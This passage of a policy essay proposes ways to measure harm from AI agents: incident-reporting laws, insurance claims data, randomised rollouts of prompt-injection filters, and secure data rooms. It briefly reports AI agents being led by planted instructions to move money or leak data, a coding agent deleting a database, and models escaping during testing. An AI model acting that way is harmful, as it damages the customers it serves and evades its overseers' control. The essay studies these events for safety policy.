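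New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the biggest AI companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and that the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The office that will receive the reports made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

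An agent that empties a small company's bank account would normally fall far below the thresholds in both states. Those thresholds are reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but they mean the reports can't show whether a filter reduces everyday theft. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Both problems would remain if other states copied the law, and Illinois has already passed a similar one.

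### Databases, insurers and outside assessors

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor offer the best access of any existing arrangements because they are open to everyone. Both rely heavily on news reports, so a rise in cases can reflect more incidents, more agents or more journalists covering AI. The European Commission wants its reporting for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's work. Shared definitions would make counts easier to compare, but the reports would still lack the denominator needed to calculate incident rates, such as the number of agents in use.

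Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information privately about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a national AI information-sharing and analysis centre. Such centres in other industries mainly circulate warnings about threats, not outcome data.

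Insurers could produce outcome data on agents, but some are moving towards excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These don't apply to separate cyber policies, but if cyber insurers adopted similar wording, firms would have no reason to report losses caused by agents, and insurers would no longer collect claims data on them.

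The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, created the AIUC-1 standard so that audits and technical tests of an agent could support insurance for it. A certificate records the state of an agent's defences on a given date, but it doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer losses. Insurers could test whether they do by publishing the number of certified and uncertified customers and the claims from each group. The UK government's 92% figure for Cyber Essentials is hard to assess because it was published as a ratio without those counts.

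Outside assessors have the best access to AI companies' internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

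These arrangements were not set up to measure incidents among customers. Assessors could do so only if their scope covered customer sessions and the company could legally show them those records. Redactions could also make the results much less useful. If a company removed the total number of sessions as a trade secret, readers might learn that 40 sessions were harmful but would again be unable to calculate a rate.

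### A minimal shared record

All three designs below could use the same basic record. A company would keep one entry for each agent and start a new one whenever the agent's model, permissions or defences changed. Here is an invented entry for one month.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Invoice assistant, version 3.2 | Separates old models from new ones |
| Permissions | Reads mail, pays up to $500 | Shows how much damage is possible |
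| Defences, with start dates | Input filter since 1 March, payment approval since 10 June | Gives the order of events |
| Sessions | 412,000 | Provides the denominator |
| Attacks detected | 96 | Gives a partial measure of threat |
| Confirmed harm | 3 sessions, $1,140 lost | Provides the outcome |
| Sample of sessions without a known incident | 1,000 | Allows comparison and a search for missed attacks |

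The entry gives a rate of 0.7 harmful sessions per 100,000. Companies' rates would be comparable only if every company used the same definition of harm. They could count a session as harmful if planted instructions led the agent to move money, send data to someone who had no right to it, or alter or delete files, and the customer or an investigator confirmed it. Harm without an attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a database, should be counted separately, because a defence against prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

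Researchers can use the sample for a case-control study of details that would take too much work to record for every session. Suppose the agent had permission to send email in 60 of 100 harmful sessions and 200 of 1,000 random sessions from the same months. The odds ratio would be 6, with a 95% interval from about 3.9 to 9.2, so that permission would deserve close attention.

A random sample is much less useful for finding missed attacks. If reviewers check 10,000 apparently clean sessions and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. Reviewers should concentrate on suspicious sessions, as Microsoft's specialists did when estimating account takeovers. Suppose harm occurs once per 100,000 sessions, always among the 1% in which an agent reads outside text and then sends something out. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 1,000, so reviewing 3,000 of those sessions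 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

The record should come from the platform's own settings wherever possible. In the IRONSCALES survey that Hinton describes, 39% of the companies that had an agent incident said an employee had given an AI tool access that the security team wouldn't have approved. A security manager filling in a questionnaire from memory would have left that access out.

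### Design 1: randomise who gets a defence first

The first design is a staggered rollout of a new filter on a large agent platform, in which a lottery decides which customers get it first.

The platform has enough sessions to detect effects on rare harm. Suppose prompt injection causes harm once per 100,000 sessions and the filter halves that rate. By the formula for trials of organisations, the platform would need about 4.7 million sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would expect about 47 harmful sessions in the comparison group and 23 or 24 in the protected group. With a million sessions a day, it would have enough for both groups in under ten days.

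| Harmful sessions without the defence | Reduction to detect | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 35 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 47 million |

These figures assume that sessions are independent, which they aren't. One attacker may hit the same customer many times, and colleagues may share an infected document. The platform should therefore randomise whole customers. The number of sessions then has to grow by this factor:

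1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of sessions per customer, and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are across one customer's sessions, from 0 (no more alike than sessions at different customers) to 1 (identical). With 10,000 sessions per customer and a *ρ* of only 0.0001, the factor is 2, so each group needs 9.4 million sessions.

A single successful campaign can still distort the result. If it causes 30 harmful sessions at one customer, the filter may look useless or very effective, depending on which group that customer was randomly assigned to. The platform should also report how many customers suffered harm, and run the trial long enough to include several campaigns. Ten days would rarely be long enough, even if the trial satisfied the formula.

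#### Attackers who move elsewhere

Attackers may notice that some customers are harder to attack and target the others instead. Suppose the protected and comparison groups would each have 50 harmful sessions without the filter, and the filter stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the second column below, attackers also move half of their attempts from the protected group to the comparison group.

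| | Attackers stay | Half the attempts move |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions, protected group | 25 | 12.5 |
| Harmful sessions, comparison group | 50 | 75 |
| Apparent reduction | 50% | 83% |

The trial would greatly exaggerate the filter's benefit, since the filter would only halve the harm once every customer had it. The platform can check whether attackers are moving to unprotected customers by varying the share of protected customers between industries. It might give the filter to 20% of customers in some industries and 80% in others, choosing the industries by lottery. If unprotected customers suffer more attacks in the 80% industries, attackers are probably moving.

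How likely this is depends on the attack. An attacker who emails firms one by one can stop targeting the firms where nothing works, but one who hides instructions on a public web page can't easily choose which agents read it.

#### Undetected attacks

Like EDR, a filter that helps the platform detect attacks can look less effective than it is. To avoid this, the platform needs to look for harm the same way in both groups. It could run a separate detector over both groups' logs, have reviewers check suspicious sessions without knowing which group they came from, and ask all customers about unauthorised payments or leaks. The platform will still miss some harm, but its estimate of the percentage reduction will be correct if it misses the same share in both groups.

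#### Whether it is right to withhold a defence

If a company already had good evidence that a defence prevented serious harm, it would be wrong to withhold it from customers just to measure it. But a new filter often has uncertain benefits and known drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate work. Companies often release new features to a few customers first to catch faults. Choosing those customers by lottery would change who goes first without necessarily making anyone wait longer.

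Some customers shouldn't be in the comparison group, such as those whose agents control large payments or medical systems. The platform could give them the filter immediately and randomise the rest. An independent monitor could also check the results partway through. If the monitor saw 24 harmful sessions in the comparison group and four in the protected group, the platform should give everyone the filter, because a split that uneven would occur only about once in 5,500 trials if the filter had no effect. The monitor needs to set this kind of stopping rule in advance, because repeated checks make false positives more likely.

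Where a defence is already standard, the platform could compare two versions of it. This would show which version to keep, but not the total benefit of having the defence.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would have to run this trial themselves, because they control both the rollout and the logs. No new law is needed, although some customer contracts might have to change. Before the trial starts, each company should publish its plan, including the main outcome, and promise to publish the result whatever it is. Outside assessors could check the lottery and the counts, if their agreements covered the trial and didn't let the company delay unfavourable results for long.

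### Design 2: link verified settings to insurance claims

A platform trial can miss harm that appears later or elsewhere, such as a payment that a bank finds to be fraudulent a month later. Insurers are more likely to hear about such losses. In the second design, insurers would record a customer's agent settings when the policy begins and compare them with later claims.

The customer would authorise the platform to send the insurer a dated record of permissions and defences, updated monthly. The insurer would no longer have to rely on a form, on which a firm could truthfully answer yes to a broad question about agents and still have large gaps. In the IRONSCALES survey, 93% of respondents said their incident response plan covered AI agents, but only 52% had formal policies, controls and response processes all in place.

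Insurers would also have to start recording in each claim file whether an agent took or approved the harmful action, which agent it was, and whether planted instructions caused the action.

The number of customers limits this kind of study more than it limits a platform trial. Suppose 0.15% of insured firms claim for an agent-related loss each year, about a tenth of Coalition's overall claims frequency. Detecting a defence that halves this rate would take about 31,000 firms with the defence and as many without. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, so a large insurer could complete the study in a year if enough policyholders used agents and the defence wasn't nearly universal. Customers would probably change models several times in that year, so the study would work better for lasting practices, such as payment caps and human approval, than for one version of a filter.

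Confounding would remain a problem, so analysts should compare firms in the same industry that have similar numbers of agents with similar permissions, and publish the counts in each group.

An insurer could reduce confounding by offering free help with setting up payment approval to half of its customers, chosen by lottery. It could then compare claims from everyone offered the help with claims from everyone else. Nobody would lose a protection they already had. But if the offer raised use of payment approval only from 30% to 60%, the difference in claims would be small. At the same claim rate, the insurer would need about 360,000 firms per group to detect it, far more than Coalition has.

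Several insurers would therefore have to pool their results. US state regulators could make this possible by requiring insurers to report the number of policyholders and claims for each type of agent defence, as they could for EDR. Regulators would also need to make insurers disclose how many policies exclude AI losses, because otherwise an increase in exclusions would look like a fall in incidents.

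### Design 3: study company logs in a secure room

The third design combines records that no single platform or insurer has. An attacker may send the same hidden instruction to agents from four companies, while the resulting losses appear at a bank. A trusted body could hold records from the companies and the bank, and replace each customer's name with the same code in every record, so that researchers could connect an agent's settings with later harm.

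Access could work as it did in the secure room at Israel's statistics bureau, where staff cleared every result before it left the room. Raw emails and prompts could stay at the companies. For many questions, each company could run the same program on its own logs and send only the counts to the body, but auditors would have to check that the logs were complete.

The staff would need to check each result both on its own and against earlier releases. Suppose one table shows 12 incidents at 50 hospitals and a later one shows 11 incidents at 49 of the same hospitals. Neither table alone identifies a victim, but anyone who knows which hospital left the group can work out that it had an incident.

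Comparisons based on pooled logs would still be confounded, because customers choose their own permissions and defences. The dates in the logs would at least let researchers run a panel study of customers who changed a setting. Researchers could also combine results from several platforms' trials. If a filter halved harm on one platform and did nothing on another, differences in permissions might explain why.

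#### Who could run it

Scott recommends that one US federal body collect and publish data on harm from cyber incidents, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for unemployment. Such a body could also hold agent records. It would be better placed than an industry group to keep the same definitions for years and to publish unwelcome results. Congress would have to create it, fund it and give it power to demand records, and the abandoned plan for a Bureau of Cyber Statistics suggests that this will take a long time.

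The EU could begin sooner by asking AI companies for the number of sessions and the defences in use whenever it asks them about safety incidents. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* page lists information requests, evaluations and fines among the AI Office's powers.

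The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime after release, including data from the firms that use them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for providers' monitoring plans. If the template included the fields in the shared record, providers would routinely collect denominators. The Commission would still need a legal basis for giving researchers access, and the rules would still not cover most office assistants.

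An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The data companies provide to a secure room also needs verification, because even a perfect analysis will give the wrong answer if a company leaves out its worst week.

### Could disclosure help attackers or hurt the companies?

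The underlying data, like CIRCIA's records, would give attackers a list of targets and should stay confidential. A finding that human approval cuts fraudulent payments by 40%, for example, would be much less useful to a criminal. The body could publish such findings promptly and withhold descriptions of attacks until platforms had fixed the weakness. Delaying everything for long would be a mistake, because a model may be obsolete within months.

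Companies may worry more about regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) describes later demands for testimony, including from people at other AI companies.

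The FTC has a legitimate reason to examine whether companies misled their customers, and internal incident records may be the best evidence. But the inquiry also gives companies a reason to write less down. There is no public evidence that any AI company has done so, though many breach lawyers stopped commissioning written reports after the Capital One ruling.

A limited legal protection could help by preventing regulators and plaintiffs from using the shared record itself against the company that supplied it, while still letting them investigate the incident and obtain the original logs in the usual way. This resembles the protection for reports under the US law on critical infrastructure and would have the same weakness, because a company that fears its original logs will be used against it might stop keeping them. The protection would therefore need to come with a rule that requires platforms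 to keep basic logs for a fixed period. The European Commission has made a milder statement, mentioned by act legal, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement doesn't prevent an investigation.

In the United States, only Congress could give this protection against both federal agencies and private lawsuits. The protection shouldn't cover companies that falsify records or hide incidents from the people harmed.

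### Disasters too rare to count

Even millions of sessions provide little evidence about the worst outcomes. If a trial of 4.7 million sessions ends without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1.6 million. At that rate, a platform with 100 million sessions a year would expect more than 60 disasters annually. A trial can show that a filter reduces ordinary theft without establishing that it would stop an agent from shutting down a hospital.

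Investigators can learn more from cases like the Hugging Face incident by studying them individually. That incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a record of customers' sessions wouldn't have included it. Investigators would want to know how the models got out, which barriers failed, when anyone noticed and whether other companies use the same barriers. Those details can justify an urgent repair after a single case, well before anyone could calculate a rate.

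An independent investigator would need the power to demand logs, interview staff and publish without the company's approval. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the publication requirement, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Governments would have to create a body with legal powers and protect it better than the US protected its Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members lost their posts during an investigation.
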